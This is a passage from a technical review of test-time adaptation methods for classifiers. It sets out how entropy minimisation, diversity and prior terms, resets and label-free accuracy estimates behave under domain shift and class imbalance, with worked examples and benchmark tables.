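The four-input example shows how this can work. Let the predictor add its own bias a to the online logits, and train a and b with the same step size. For an input with target logit v, the push on both is

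v · pᵒ(1 − pᵒ) − (pᵒ − pʳ)

where pᵒ and pʳ are now the two branches' probabilities of A. The first push is +0.082, as in Tent. But as a grows, the online branch runs ahead of the target branch, and the second term increasingly holds it back. Both biases settle at about 0.49. The fourth input keeps a target logit of −0.51 and stays in class B, so three of the four predictions remain correct. If a could not change, the method would be Tent again, and all four inputs would end up in A.

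Chen and colleagues tested five networks, including small ones that collapse easily, on ImageNet-C at level 5. In one experiment, the images arrived sorted by class. In another, the networks adapted one image at a time, using only images they had initially misclassified, and Chen and colleagues then measured accuracy on all images.

| Method | Sorted by class | Only misclassified images |
|---|---|---|
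| No adaptation | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| Tent | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| SAR | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| DeYO | 43.1% | 29.8% |
| ZeroSiam | 52.9% | 52.0% |

The second column resembles an experiment by Press and colleagues, in which Tent still improved under a milder shift after all correctly classified images were deleted. Under the three noise corruptions at level 5, Tent brought ViT-Base to 28.8% accuracy when it adapted to all images one at a time, but to 0.2% when it adapted only to the misclassified ones. ZeroSiam reached 52.5% and 53.0% in the same two settings. Initial errors can therefore do serious damage under a severe shift, depending on the method.

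The predictor's ability to absorb shortcuts explains only part of ZeroSiam's gain over Tent. On class-sorted streams, ViT-Base reached 47.3% with Tent, 64.1% with ZeroSiam, and 60.7% with a version of ZeroSiam whose predictor was fixed at the identity plus small random numbers. A fixed predictor can't absorb anything during adaptation, so most of the gain seems to come from the mismatch between the branches.

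ZeroSiam is also cheap. It took 193 seconds to process 50,000 images, the same as Tent, while SAR took 382.

### Splitting the entropy loss

*Decoupled Entropy Minimization* changes the loss itself. Since log pₖ = sₖ − log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), the entropy of a prediction is the sum of two parts:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖsₖ + log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Lowering the first part rewards high scores for classes that are already probable. Lowering the second counteracts this by pushing every score down in proportion to its class's probability. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the parts are −1.58 and 2.41, which add up to an entropy of 0.83.

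The paper attributes reward collapse and easy-class bias to the fixed relation between the reward and the brake in the usual loss. Its method, AdaDEM, rescales the reward so that confident inputs keep contributing, and replaces the brake with a term based on marginal entropy, the entropy of the averaged predictions. AdaDEM is a borderline case here because this term brings back information about how predictions are spread over the classes.

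### Is a direct force against skew necessary?

Long runs are difficult for methods that only filter or smooth updates, because a small remaining bias has time to grow. Niu and colleagues ran class-sorted streams through all 15 corruptions, once with a reset before each corruption and once without. ROID, which gives more weight to inputs with unusual predictions, also continually mixes the source weights back into the model.

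| Method | ResNet-50, with resets | ResNet-50, without | ViT-Base, with resets | ViT-Base, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 22.0% | 0.4% | 47.3% | 2.3% |
| DeYO | 43.9% | 9.7% | 62.3% | 43.2% |
| SAR | 37.2% | 27.4% | 58.0% | 60.9% |
| ROID | 39.5% | 39.6% | 54.8% | 56.8% |
| SAR² | 51.7% | 49.3% | 64.6% | 63.4% |

DeYO selects its inputs more carefully than SAR and outperformed it with resets, but collapsed on the ResNet without them. SAR also lost almost ten points on the ResNet, despite its automatic recovery. ROID and SAR² were stable on both models, and both include a component that counters skew. That component may not be the reason for their stability, since ROID's source weights and SAR²'s redundancy penalty could also explain it.

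ZeroSiam is the best evidence that a defence can work without a class-balance term. With resets, its results on class-sorted streams come to 51.6% for the ResNet and 64.1% for ViT-Base, almost the same as those of SAR². On the long stream of mixed corruptions it did worse than SAR², with 40.4% against 43.3% on the ResNet and 57.1% against 61.2% on ViT-Base.

Kang and Guo compared two methods on vision-language models: SAR, which has no target class distribution, and CAMA, whose prior term has a nearly uniform one. On ImageNet-C, SAR raised the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 from 24.5% to 29.7%, while CAMA raised it to 34.9%. SAR reduced the accuracy of ConvNeXt-CLIP to 1.6%. ImageNet-C's classes are equally common, which suits CAMA's target, but a wrong target can't explain SAR's failure because SAR doesn't use one.

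ROID normally includes a correction that assumes all classes are equally common, which is risky on streams with uneven batches. Niu and colleagues switched it off because they found that it significantly reduced accuracy in their settings.

Methods without a target should have their clearest advantage when the whole stream is skewed. SAR and ZeroSiam, like DSBR, would leave a perfect, fully confident classifier unchanged on a 90/10 stream. But the class-sorted streams are balanced overall, so they don't test this advantage. The closest evidence comes from Weerasinghe and colleagues' streams with only 100 of ImageNet-C's 1,000 classes, where SAR did better than Tent but still got worse after a good start.

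## When do diversity and prior terms fail under a large domain gap?

Diversity and prior terms control how often a model predicts each class. After a small shift, this is often enough, because most groups of inputs are still on the right side of the decision boundary and making the predictions more even corrects the rest. Under a large domain gap, these terms can fail because the predictions have become too similar to separate, or because whole groups of inputs have been assigned the wrong labels. They can also fail when the class frequencies change along with the appearance of the images, since an even spread is then the wrong target.

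### When all predictions coincide

When every input in a batch gets the same prediction p, the mutual information is zero, whether p is uniform or puts all the probability on one class. Information maximisation therefore gives a collapsed batch the same score as a batch of uniform predictions.

The nuclear norm does distinguish them, but in the wrong direction. If all rows of the prediction matrix are equal, only one singular value is above zero, and the nuclear norm equals the Frobenius norm:

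N = F = √B · √(Σₖ pₖ²)

If all B predictions in a batch are the same vector p, the nuclear norm is highest under total collapse, when p puts all the probability on one class and the norm equals √B.

Near this limit, if two inputs both start with a probability of 0.9 for class A, training can either move their predictions apart or move both towards A.

| Probabilities of A | Average entropy | Mutual information | Nuclear norm |
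|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.90 (start) | 0.325 | 0 | 1.281 |
| 0.95 and 0.85 (apart) | 0.311 | 0.014 | 1.360 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 (together) | 0.199 | 0 | 1.345 |

Mutual information increases only with the move apart, while the nuclear norm increases with both moves, and by similar amounts (0.080 and 0.065). With the nuclear norm, the outcome therefore depends on which move is easier for the network.

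Compressed features make it much easier to move both logits in the same direction than in opposite directions. Suppose each input's logit is b + w·x, where x is +c for one input and −c for the other, and w starts just above zero. Changing b shifts both logits equally in the same direction, while changing w shifts them equally in opposite directions. In one gradient step on the nuclear norm, the shared shift is 0.8/c² times as large as the opposing shift. For c = 1 the ratio is 0.8, so the opposing shift is slightly larger. For c = 0.1 the ratio is 80, so nearly all of the step makes both predictions more confident in A. The factor 0.8 is 2p − 1, so a stronger initial bias also favours the shared shift.

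Information maximisation gives little reward for separating predictions that are nearly identical. If two probabilities lie a small distance d above and below their mean p, their mutual information is about d²/(2p(1 − p)). Halving d cuts this reward to a quarter, whereas the nuclear norm's reward for separation only halves. When the predictions coincide, the gradient of mutual information is zero. Maximising it would leave the network close to its initial biased predictions, although it would not complete the collapse. The small differences it does enlarge may come from noise in the images rather than their classes.

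Kang and Guo derive how quickly the signal disappears. If all features lie within ε of a common direction, two images' logits for the same class can differ by at most δ = 2ε/τ, where τ is the temperature. The softmax doesn't enlarge this difference, so the probabilities of two predictions differ by at most δ in total. A standard inequality for the entropies of similar distributions then gives, for δ ≤ 1,

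I ≤ (δ/2) · log(K − 1) + h(δ/2)

where h(x) is the entropy of a two-way split into x and 1 − x. With ten classes and a temperature of 0.01, a radius of 0.001 limits the mutual information to 0.54, and a radius of 0.0001 limits it to 0.08. The maximum for ten classes is 2.30.

Although both losses can lose their signal, CLIP's features are nowhere near this compact, even under strong noise, and the experiments suggest that enough signal remains. On the four CIFAR-10-C corruptions where Tent made CLIP collapse, CAMA lowered the mean cosine similarity between features from 0.91 to 0.68, below the 0.79 of clean images, and raised accuracy from 43.7% to 70.2%. Across all 15 corruptions, CAMA gained more where CLIP had lost more accuracy (a correlation of 0.93), although a low starting point also leaves more room for improvement. Nuclear-norm maximisation also gained more on the harder Office-Home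 tasks.

A prior term still has a gradient when all predictions are the same, because it depends only on their mean. However, CAMA gives it less weight under the most harmful corruptions. The weight λ averages 2.1 on CIFAR-10-C noise and 5.6 on the weather corruptions. CAMA computes λ by dividing the size of the entropy gradient by the size of the prior gradient, and a large bias probably makes the prior gradient large. The lower weight was still sufficient under noise, where accuracy rose from 44.7% to 71.3%.

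### Balanced predictions under the wrong labels

Swapping two columns of the prediction matrix doesn't change the mutual-information or nuclear-norm loss, because the entropy of each row, the entropy of the mean prediction and the singular values all stay the same. If we swap the "cat" and "dog" columns for the healthy model in the first section, its mutual information stays at 0.49 and its nuclear norm at 3.41, but only the two lorries still have the right label. With ten classes, there are 3,628,800 ways to match names to groups, and each loss has the same value for all of them.

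An accurate class prior removes part of this ambiguity. If the target is 90% A and 10% B, exchanging the two labels raises KL(p̄‖π) from 0 to 1.76, but if the classes are equally common, the KL stays at 0. A skewed prior still constrains only the class totals, so a model can mislabel equal numbers of A and B inputs without raising the KL.

The starting point therefore has to determine which class label each group gets. In a five-class visualisation, Liang and colleagues found that information maximisation alone matched some of the target data to the wrong source class. SHOT's centroid pseudo-labels are meant to correct such mismatches, and a small calculation shows when they can.

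Take two equally large groups of pictures, cats and dogs, each tightly clustered in feature space. Let a be the average probability of "dog" among the cats, and b the average probability of "dog" among the dogs. SHOT weights each picture by its predicted probabilities, so on a line from the cats (0) to the dogs (1), the centroids lie at

"dog" centroid = b / (a + b)

"cat" centroid = (1 − b) / (2 − a − b)

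The "dog" centroid is the one closer to the dogs whenever b is larger than a.

| a (cats) | b (dogs) | "Cat" centroid | "Dog" centroid | Pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.75 | All correct |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Undetermined |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.36 | All wrong |

In the first row, the model may label every picture "cat", but the pseudo-labels are all correct because the dogs still get a higher "dog" probability than the cats do. This order is enough to compute useful centroids, which is how SHOT can recover from a large bias. In the second row, the predictions carry no information about the group, so the centroids coincide. In the third row, the shift has reversed the order, so the pseudo-labels swap "cat" and "dog", and training on them makes the model more confident in the swapped labels.

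Class counts can't reveal such errors. After CAMA adapted CLIP RN50 to CIFAR-10-C, the most-predicted class received 11.1% of the images on average, close to the true share of 10%, but 41.7% of all predictions were wrong. These averages don't show whether the model had swapped the labels of whole groups of images or made scattered errors. Either way, balancing the classes further could correct very few of the errors.

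### Bird recordings from new places

When the inputs look different, the mix of classes often differs too. Boudiaf, Denton and colleagues (2023), in *In Search for a Generalizable Method for Source Free Domain Adaptation*, studied an extreme case where both change. They trained a network on Xeno-Canto, a public collection of about 675,000 recordings of 10,932 bird species, with each recording aimed at a particular bird. They then adapted it to recordings from microphones that pick up every sound at a site, including wind, rain and several birds at once. Each site has only a few dozen species, and how often each one appears may differ from Xeno-Canto.

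The network takes spectrograms as input, which are images of a sound's frequencies over time, so methods from computer vision apply directly. Boudiaf and colleagues adapted the network on 75% of the recordings from each of six sites and tested it on the rest. They chose each method's settings on a seventh site, after about 200 trial runs per method, and kept those settings fixed.

Many clips contain several species, and in the main experiment the network could assign several labels to each clip. To check whether this explained the failures, the researchers ran a second test using only clips with a single annotated bird. The table gives the mean accuracy over five runs of that test. The species counts are for each site's full dataset, including clips left out of the test.

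| Site | Species | No adaptation | Tent | Pseudo-labels | SHOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Nevada | 56 | 29.9% | 7.3% | 60.2% | 23.9% |
| Powdermill | 48 | 51.4% | 74.3% | 93.1% | 15.2% |
| Hawai'i | 27 | 24.0% | 29.9% | 50.0% | 6.8% |
| Caples | 78 | 15.4% | 8.0% | 33.7% | 17.6% |
| Sapsucker Woods | 96 | 33.5% | 5.4% | 58.7% | 21.9% |
| Colombia | 63 | 19.6% | 5.0% | 24.0% | 18.9% |

SHOT lowered the model's accuracy at five of the six sites. Plain pseudo-labels raised it at all six, so the model's predictions still contained useful information, and the domain gap alone can't explain the drops under SHOT.

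SHOT lost the most at Powdermill and in Hawai'i, the only two sites where Tent helped. This is probably because a few species dominate the single-bird clips from these sites. Tent has no diversity term, so it can concentrate its predictions on a few species, which would be mostly right here. SHOT's diversity term would instead reward spreading each batch of 64 clips over many species. At the other four sites, Tent dropped to between 5% and 8%, and SHOT did much better. The pattern is consistent with a diversity term that helps against collapse but hurts when the classes are very uneven. However, it rests on two sites, and SHOT differs from Tent in other ways too.

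The same study included image benchmarks, with settings chosen on three ImageNet-C corruptions. On VisDA-C, SHOT raised accuracy from 51.8% to 76.1%, the best result of the eight methods tested. At Powdermill, the source model started at almost the same accuracy (51.4%), but SHOT lowered it to 15.2%. The source model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a diversity term will help.

On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the source model reached 21.7% accuracy. SHOT raised this to 26.2% and Tent to 27.6%, while pseudo-labels lowered it to 2.0%. SHOT avoided the failure of pseudo-labels but gained slightly less than Tent, perhaps because a batch of 64 images is too small to estimate the frequencies of 1,000 classes well.

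Boudiaf and colleagues list several possible causes of the poor results on birds that they can't separate:

- the change from images to sound
- the severity of the shift
- the strong imbalance between species
- the variety of sounds within a species, since the same bird has both songs and calls.

SHOT still failed in the single-bird test, so having several labels per clip is not the whole explanation. It did better on the full recordings, which have several labels per clip, improving mean average precision from 50.9% to 53.7% at Powdermill and from 51.8% to 57.7% in Hawai'i. The microphones and places were the same in both tests, which again suggests that poor sound quality alone doesn't make SHOT fail. However, the two tests also used different clips, output functions and metrics.

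Batch-normalisation statistics may also have contributed to SHOT's losses, because the search could choose between source and target statistics for each method. Replacing only the network's source statistics with those of the target data, a method called AdaBN, lowered accuracy at every site, for example from 51.4% to 30.9% at Powdermill. The comparison also didn't test SHOT's diversity term separately from its entropy and pseudo-label terms.

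### How NOTELA replaces the class target

The remedy that Boudiaf and colleagues propose, NOTELA, sets no target for the class frequencies. It relies on similar recordings having similar labels:

1. The network predicts each recording without any noise.
2. For each recording i, the method finds its mutual nearest neighbours in feature space, meaning recordings that each appear on the other's list of closest matches.
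3. It combines the recording's own prediction with those of its neighbours into a soft pseudo-label.
4. It trains the network to reproduce this label while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, makes the task harder.

The pseudo-label for class k is proportional to

pᵢₖ^(1/α) · exp((λ/α) · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ pⱼₖ)

Here wᵢⱼ is one divided by the number of mutual neighbours, so the sum is roughly the neighbours' average prediction. A larger α makes the label softer, and a larger λ gives the neighbours more influence. If a recording's prediction is (0.6, 0.4), its neighbours average (0.2, 0.8), and α and λ are both 1, the two products are 0.73 and 0.89, which normalise to a pseudo-label of (0.45, 0.55). The neighbours have changed the top class, and this result doesn't depend on the overall class frequencies.

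The table compares NOTELA with two related methods in the single-bird test. Dropout Student uses the same noisy training as NOTELA but without the neighbours. NRC uses neighbours but also assumes that all classes are equally common.

| Site | No adaptation | NRC | Dropout Student | NOTELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Nevada | 29.9% | 42.8% | 62.5% | 73.5% |
| Powdermill | 51.4% | 55.2% | 44.6% | 90.5% |
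| Hawai'i | 24.0% | 26.9% | 56.1% | 29.1% |
| Caples | 15.4% | 27.5% | 39.3% | 43.9% |
| Sapsucker Woods | 33.5% | 16.7% | 49.4% | 63.3% |
| Colombia | 19.6% | 29.4% | 27.7% | 32.5% |

NOTELA beat both the source model and NRC at every site, and its lead over NRC reached 47 points. This lead is consistent with NRC's uniform prior doing harm, but the two methods also define neighbours differently and use different losses. NOTELA was the most accurate method at three sites, although the paper's text gives the number as four. Pseudo-labelling was slightly better at Powdermill, and DUST, which keeps only pseudo-labels that stay consistent under dropout, led by 0.2 points in Colombia.

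The clearest failure is in Hawai'i, where leaving out the neighbours nearly doubled the accuracy. Neighbours help only if recordings of the same species lie close together in feature space. In Hawai'i, 44% of the species have fewer than 50 training recordings, compared with at most 10% at the other five sites, so the network may never have learned to group their recordings well. That would explain the result, but no experiment tests this.

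On images, NOTELA had the best accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, at 30.9%, but its 72.1% on VisDA-C was four points below SHOT, which uses a class-balance term. Such a term therefore still worked better where the class frequencies suited it. NOTELA also doesn't solve the naming problem, because when the labels of two groups are swapped, each recording's neighbours have the same wrong label.

In an ablation on the tuning site, the source model had a mean average precision of 63.8% without adaptation, and the full method raised this to 78.1%. Removing the neighbours lowered the score to 77.0%, while removing dropout lowered it to 61.3%, below the source model. Most of the gain on this site therefore came from dropout noise, which made the training task harder. The neighbours mainly added stability. Dropout Student, which doesn't use them, often improved at first and then got worse, so it would have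 needed to stop at the right moment.

### Large-gap tests since 2025

In more recent tests, a diversity term often helps under a large gap, but it can still fail badly. The table collects six comparisons. The first four come from *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), and the two lidar tasks come from *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Geospatial Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation* (Gao, Cao and colleagues, 2026).

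| Target data | Measure | No adaptation | Tent | SHOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue from another hospital (Camelyon17) | Accuracy | 62.3% | 62.3% | 80.3% |
| Art, cartoons and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | Accuracy | 41.8% | 42.1% | 48.8% |
| Bird calls | Macro F1 | 22.7% | 23.2% | 26.8% |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | Worst-group accuracy | 55.4% | 55.4% | 13.9% |
| Drone lidar, from a photo-based source | Mean overlap | 48.8% | 49.5% | 33.2% |
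| Street lidar, from an aerial source | Mean overlap | 56.1% | 36.5% | 61.3% |

Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each class and gives every class equal weight. Overlap is the number of points correctly assigned to a class, divided by the number that belong to the class or that the model assigned to it.

SHOT improved four of the six results and made the other two much worse. None of the six comparisons includes a nuclear-norm term, and we can't tell from the scores whether predictions had become nearly identical, so the comparisons don't test the loss of signal. They are mainly evidence about wrong labels and changed class frequencies.

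The largest gain, 18 points, came on tissue images, where the two classes are about equally common. A large domain gap alone therefore doesn't make a diversity term fail when the class proportions it targets are right. SHOT also gained four points on bird calls, which qualifies the 2023 study's result on similar data. But the standard deviation over ten runs was 5.1 points, so a single run could easily have done worse than no adaptation. Liu and colleagues chose each method's settings by measured performance, which a user without labels couldn't do.

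In both lidar tasks, a network classifies the points of a three-dimensional scan. For the first, Gao and colleagues trained the network on scenes reconstructed from largely synthetic aerial photographs, then adapted it to precise drone scans of German villages. SHOT lowered the overlap for vegetation from 55.7% to 14.0% and for vehicles from 20.0% to 4.4%, because it labelled many other points as vehicles. If it had found every vehicle point, an overlap of 4.4% would mean that it labelled about 23 points as vehicles for each real one.

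Gao and colleagues blame the centroid pseudo-labels, which they say draw ambiguous points towards dominant classes. That explanation doesn't fit the excess of vehicles well, since vehicles presumably make up few of the points in a village. A pull towards equal shares for the five classes would explain the excess more directly. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, but in both the model confidently predicts the wrong class.

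An addition to SHOT that ties the model to its own earlier predictions raised the mean overlap on this task from 33.2% to 50.4%. On the second task, it lowered SHOT's result from 61.3% to 32.3%, with overlaps close to zero for power lines, poles and fences. The combination kept SHOT's diversity term, but this did not prevent the near-zero overlaps on these rare classes.

The second task goes from aircraft scans to scans from a vehicle on a Toronto street, which changes both the viewpoint and the class frequencies. TTYD, which uses the source class frequencies as its prior, reached a mean overlap of only 41.5%, and its overlap for cars fell from 46.9% to 0.4%. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the prior, since the aerial data contain a different mix of classes.

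The paper's baselines suggest that the prior explains at most part of TTYD's drop in overlap. AdaBN, which uses no prior, lowered the overlap for cars to 12.5% and the mean to 40.4%. TTYD also works through the normalisation layers, so new batch statistics may account for most of its drop. On the first task, TTYD did better than no adaptation, with a mean overlap of 51.7%.

LoGo, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, takes its prior from the model's own predictions on the target data. It builds the pseudo-labels in three steps:

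1. It averages the predictions over several altered copies of each scan and counts how often each class comes first.
2. It assigns points to class centroids so that the total distance is small and the class totals match these counts.
3. It keeps a pseudo-label only if this assignment agrees with the averaged prediction.

The class totals stop one class from absorbing too many points, but they also preserve any bias in the counts. Removing the agreement check in step 3 lowered LoGo's score from 54.8% to 52.8% on the first task and from 73.5% to 66.1% on the second.

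This success seems to conflict with CAMA's experiments, where the average prediction was a poor target. LoGo's source models explain much of the difference, because they already classified 82% and 92% of the points correctly. Their class shares could therefore be off by at most 18 and 8 percentage points in total. Their mean overlap was low mainly because they did badly on rare classes. LoGo's prior would be much less reliable for a model that gets most of its predictions wrong.

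**Online comments.** The steepest fall in the table was on a text task, deciding whether an online comment is toxic. The score is the accuracy for the worst-performing group, where groups depend on toxicity and on the demographic identities mentioned. SHOT scored 13.9%, even with the best settings in its search. If toxic comments are a small minority, pushing the predictions towards equal class shares would make the model flag many harmless comments. Liu and colleagues don't test this explanation, and the score alone doesn't show which class the model over-predicted.

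The same paper does, however, use this information-maximisation loss in a variant of its own method. That method alters each comment by adding short sentences that mention demographic groups, finds the direction in which the features change most, and removes that direction before classifying. This alone raised worst-group accuracy from 55.4% to 71.8%. Training the model on the resulting pseudo-labels together with information maximisation gave 72.0%. With better pseudo-labels, then, the diversity term did no harm on these data, at least at a weight chosen using the true labels.

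## How can collapse be detected, and a regulariser tuned, without labels?

A developer who adapts a model to unlabelled data can't measure its accuracy, and the training loss is a poor substitute because entropy falls both when a model improves and when it collapses. For the six pictures in the first section, the collapsed model had the lower entropy, so anyone choosing by the loss would have picked it.

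Even before adaptation, a classifier's confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. When Press and colleagues used a ResNet-50's average confidence to estimate its accuracy on deliberately obfuscated ImageNet pictures, the estimate was off by 99.9 percentage points, so the average confidence must have been close to 100% and the accuracy close to zero.

### Resets triggered by low entropy

SAR, the 2023 method of Niu and colleagues, treats very low entropy as a sign of collapse. It keeps a moving average of the entropy, giving 90% of the weight to the old average and 10% to the newest value. When the average drops below 0.2, SAR restores the original scales and shifts of the normalisation layers. Storing a copy of these few parameters takes almost no memory.

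A threshold of 0.2 is very low for 1,000 classes, where entropy can reach 6.9, but it doesn't suit tasks with few classes. The collapsed model in the six-picture example would not trigger a reset, because its entropy is 0.25. A three-class model that gave the correct class a probability of 0.98 for every picture would trigger one, because its entropy is 0.11.

The reset rescued ViT-Base on snow and frost, but the average accuracy of the group-normalised ResNet-50 stayed at 37.0%. On images with elastic distortion, that network's accuracy was 9.2% with or without the reset, compared with 18.7% without adaptation. A model can therefore get much worse without triggering the reset, or the reset can trigger and not help.

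Restoring the weights also doesn't remove the cause of the collapse. When Kang and Guo ran SAR on ConvNeXt-CLIP, it reset the weights 11 times on ImageNet-C, but the model still put at least 43% of the images into one class on every corruption. Presumably, the restored model adapted to the same kind of images with the same loss and collapsed again.

### Scheduled resets

*RDumb* restores the source model every 1,000 steps, regardless of the model's state. Between resets it uses ETA, a form of entropy minimisation that skips inputs whose predictions are uncertain or similar to the average of earlier predictions. The paper tests the method on streams of images whose corruptions change gradually. Each stream has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual stream of 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50.

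| Method | Usual stream | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| SLR | 12.4% | 22.2% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA looked safe on the usual stream and then collapsed on two of the three long ones, so a successful short trial doesn't show that a method is stable. EATA, which is ETA with a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values, avoided this. SLR's loss includes a diversity term, which encourages even class frequencies, but SLR still did worse than no adaptation on all four streams. Its results on the easy stream had a standard deviation of 18.4 points between runs. A method with a diversity term therefore still needs monitoring, although batches of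 64 images are very small for such a term over 1,000 classes.

Scheduled resets reduce accuracy only slightly here because ETA adapts quickly. It reached its highest accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. Relearning takes only about a fifth of each cycle. On a separate set of corruptions, accuracy was 46.7% with a reset every 1,000 steps, 46.4% with one every 2,000 and 42.1% with one every 125. Resetting too often reduced accuracy more than resetting somewhat late, but measuring this required labels.

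*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that accuracy drops sharply right after each reset, and argues that one fixed reset interval is unlikely to suit every case. For example, Tent labelled nearly all the foggy images "geyser" within a few hundred updates, long before a reset at step 1,000. Resets also can't make adaptation worthwhile where it does harm from the start. On the hard stream, a Swin transformer reached 8.0% accuracy with RDumb and 9.3% without adaptation.

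Lim and colleagues decide when and how much to reset the model based on how concentrated the predicted classes are. They reset only part of the model and add a regulariser that recovers parameters that mattered for earlier data. This should preserve more of what the model has learned than a full reset, but it relies on concentrated predictions being a sign of failure.

### What the top-class share can show

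Kang and Guo count a model as collapsed when it assigns more than half of a stream to one class. On a benchmark, they can also compare this share with the true share of the most common class. A deployed system lacks the labels for that comparison, and classes are rarely equally represented in a single batch. With ten equally common classes, the largest makes up about 16% of a random batch of 64 images and about 13% of a batch of 200.

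Some knowledge of the target domain can replace the labels. If a model assigns a share q of the inputs to one class, and that class can't make up more than a share t, then

error rate ≥ q − t

Suppose an ecologist knows that no bird species accounts for more than 30% of the recordings at a site. A model that assigns 80% of them to one species must be wrong on at least half of all recordings. A hospital without such a limit can't tell whether a model that labels 85% of tissue samples as normal is biased or reflects its patients accurately. Running the source model on the same inputs shows how much adaptation has changed that share, but not which model's share is closer to the true one.

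A normal share of predictions in the most-predicted class is much weaker evidence that adaptation has worked. On five CIFAR-10-C corruptions, Tent put only 17% to 23% of the images into MetaCLIP's most-predicted class, far from the threshold for collapse. Kang and Guo's own method, CAMA, was still 5.5 to 12.8 points more accurate than Tent on those corruptions. The share also can't reveal swapped labels.

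### Estimating accuracy from changed predictions

Press and colleagues estimate accuracy from how many predictions change during adaptation. Entropy minimisation tightens clusters of features, so they expect it to change few predictions if the features already form good clusters, and many if they don't. Their method, weighted flips, has four steps:

1. Record the source model's predictions for 1,000 images and rank the images by confidence.
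2. Adapt the model with RDumb for 1,000 steps.
3. Classify the same 1,000 images again and find those whose predicted class has changed.
4. Add up the confidence ranks of the changed images and convert the sum into an accuracy.

In symbols,

WF = Σᵢ flipᵢ · cᵢ

estimated accuracy in % = 0.00036 · WF² − 0.32 · WF + 75.66

where flipᵢ is 1 if the prediction for image i changed and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is the image's confidence percentile, written as a fraction. If 200 predictions change and their average percentile is 0.4, WF is 80 and the estimate is 52%. If the same number change but their average percentile is 0.7, WF is 140 and the estimate drops to 38%, because losing confident predictions counts for more.

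Press and colleagues fitted the curve to labelled data (the ImageNet validation images and some corruptions that they didn't use for testing), then applied it to 23 other datasets. The table compares the average errors, in percentage points, with those of two alternatives. COT measures how far the model's outputs on the new data are from its outputs on familiar data.

| Data | Average confidence | COT | Weighted flips |
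|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 datasets | 26.0 | 8.2 | 5.75 |
| ImageNet-C | 10.1 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 23.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Obfuscated images | 99.9 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| NINCO (classes outside ImageNet) | 50.3 | 20.3 | 18.1 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that mislead classifiers) | 45.1 | 30.4 | 21.6 |

Weighted flips had the lowest average error and the smallest worst-case error, but COT was more accurate on all four collections of corrupted images, and most of the evidence on collapse comes from such images. The printed curve never goes below about 4.5%, so it can't identify a model that performs at chance level. That floor probably explains the error of 4.6 points on the obfuscated images.

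The method adds only about 20 forward passes per 1,000 steps, and the same curve worked for other networks without refitting. But it estimates the accuracy of the source model, not the adapted one, so it is more useful for judging the domain gap before deciding whether to adapt than for detecting collapse. Many changed predictions can mean that adaptation is correcting errors or that it is creating them. In the fog run, at least 74% of the predictions must have changed to bring the "geyser" share from 25.5% to 99.3%, but a method that raised accuracy by 30 points would also have to change at least 30% of them. Checking whether the changed predictions all moved to the same class would help tell the two cases apart.

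Weighted flips also can't rank different regularisers, because the quantity it estimates is the same for all of them. Even if someone fitted a similar curve for adapted models, an error of 5.75 points would be larger than many of the differences that matter, such as the nuclear norm's 3.4-point lead over entropy minimisation on Office-Home.

### The nuclear norm as an accuracy estimate

Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, use the nuclear norm of the prediction matrix to estimate accuracy instead of training the model to maximise it. The reasoning is that an accurate model's predictions should usually be both confident and spread over many classes. Dividing the norm N by its maximum gives a score that can't exceed 1:

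score = N / √(D · B)

B is the number of inputs, and D is the smaller of B and the number of classes. For the six pictures, the score ranks the two models correctly, but average confidence reverses their order.

| | Healthy model | Collapsed model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 33% |
| Average confidence | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Nuclear-norm score | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The score is not an accuracy. When there are at least as many inputs as classes, a completely collapsed and fully confident model scores 1/√K, where K is the number of classes. That is 0.58 for three classes and 0.10 for 100. Converting scores into accuracies therefore requires labelled examples from the same task, as it does for weighted flips.

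Class imbalance is a more serious problem. The table gives scores for three fully confident classifiers on the earlier example, which has 90 inputs in class A and 10 in class B.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Nuclear-norm score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0.89 |
| Moves 40 A inputs to B | 60% | 1.00 |
| Labels everything A | 90% | 0.71 |

The least accurate classifier gets the highest score. If we know the class frequencies, we can compare N with the value for a perfect classifier, 12.6 here, and treat a higher value as a warning. Without those frequencies, we can't tell from the score whether a classifier is accurate but uneven or partly collapsed. Like the top-class share, the score doesn't detect swapped labels.

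### Can a quantity still be a check while training maximises it?

A high nuclear norm is some evidence that a model is accurate if the model wasn't trained to increase the norm. After batch nuclear-norm maximisation, a high norm mainly shows that the optimiser worked. In the 90/10 example, training on the norm alone could produce the classifier with 60% accuracy, which would get a perfect score. Mutual information and the entropy of the mean prediction are also less reliable as evidence of accuracy when they are part of the loss.

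A bad value is still informative. If a model's predictions stay concentrated in one class even though the loss rewards spreading them out, either the regulariser is too weak or the target data really are that uneven. A check is more useful when the loss doesn't act on it directly. For a method like Tent, which only minimises entropy, the top-class share and the nuclear norm both qualify.

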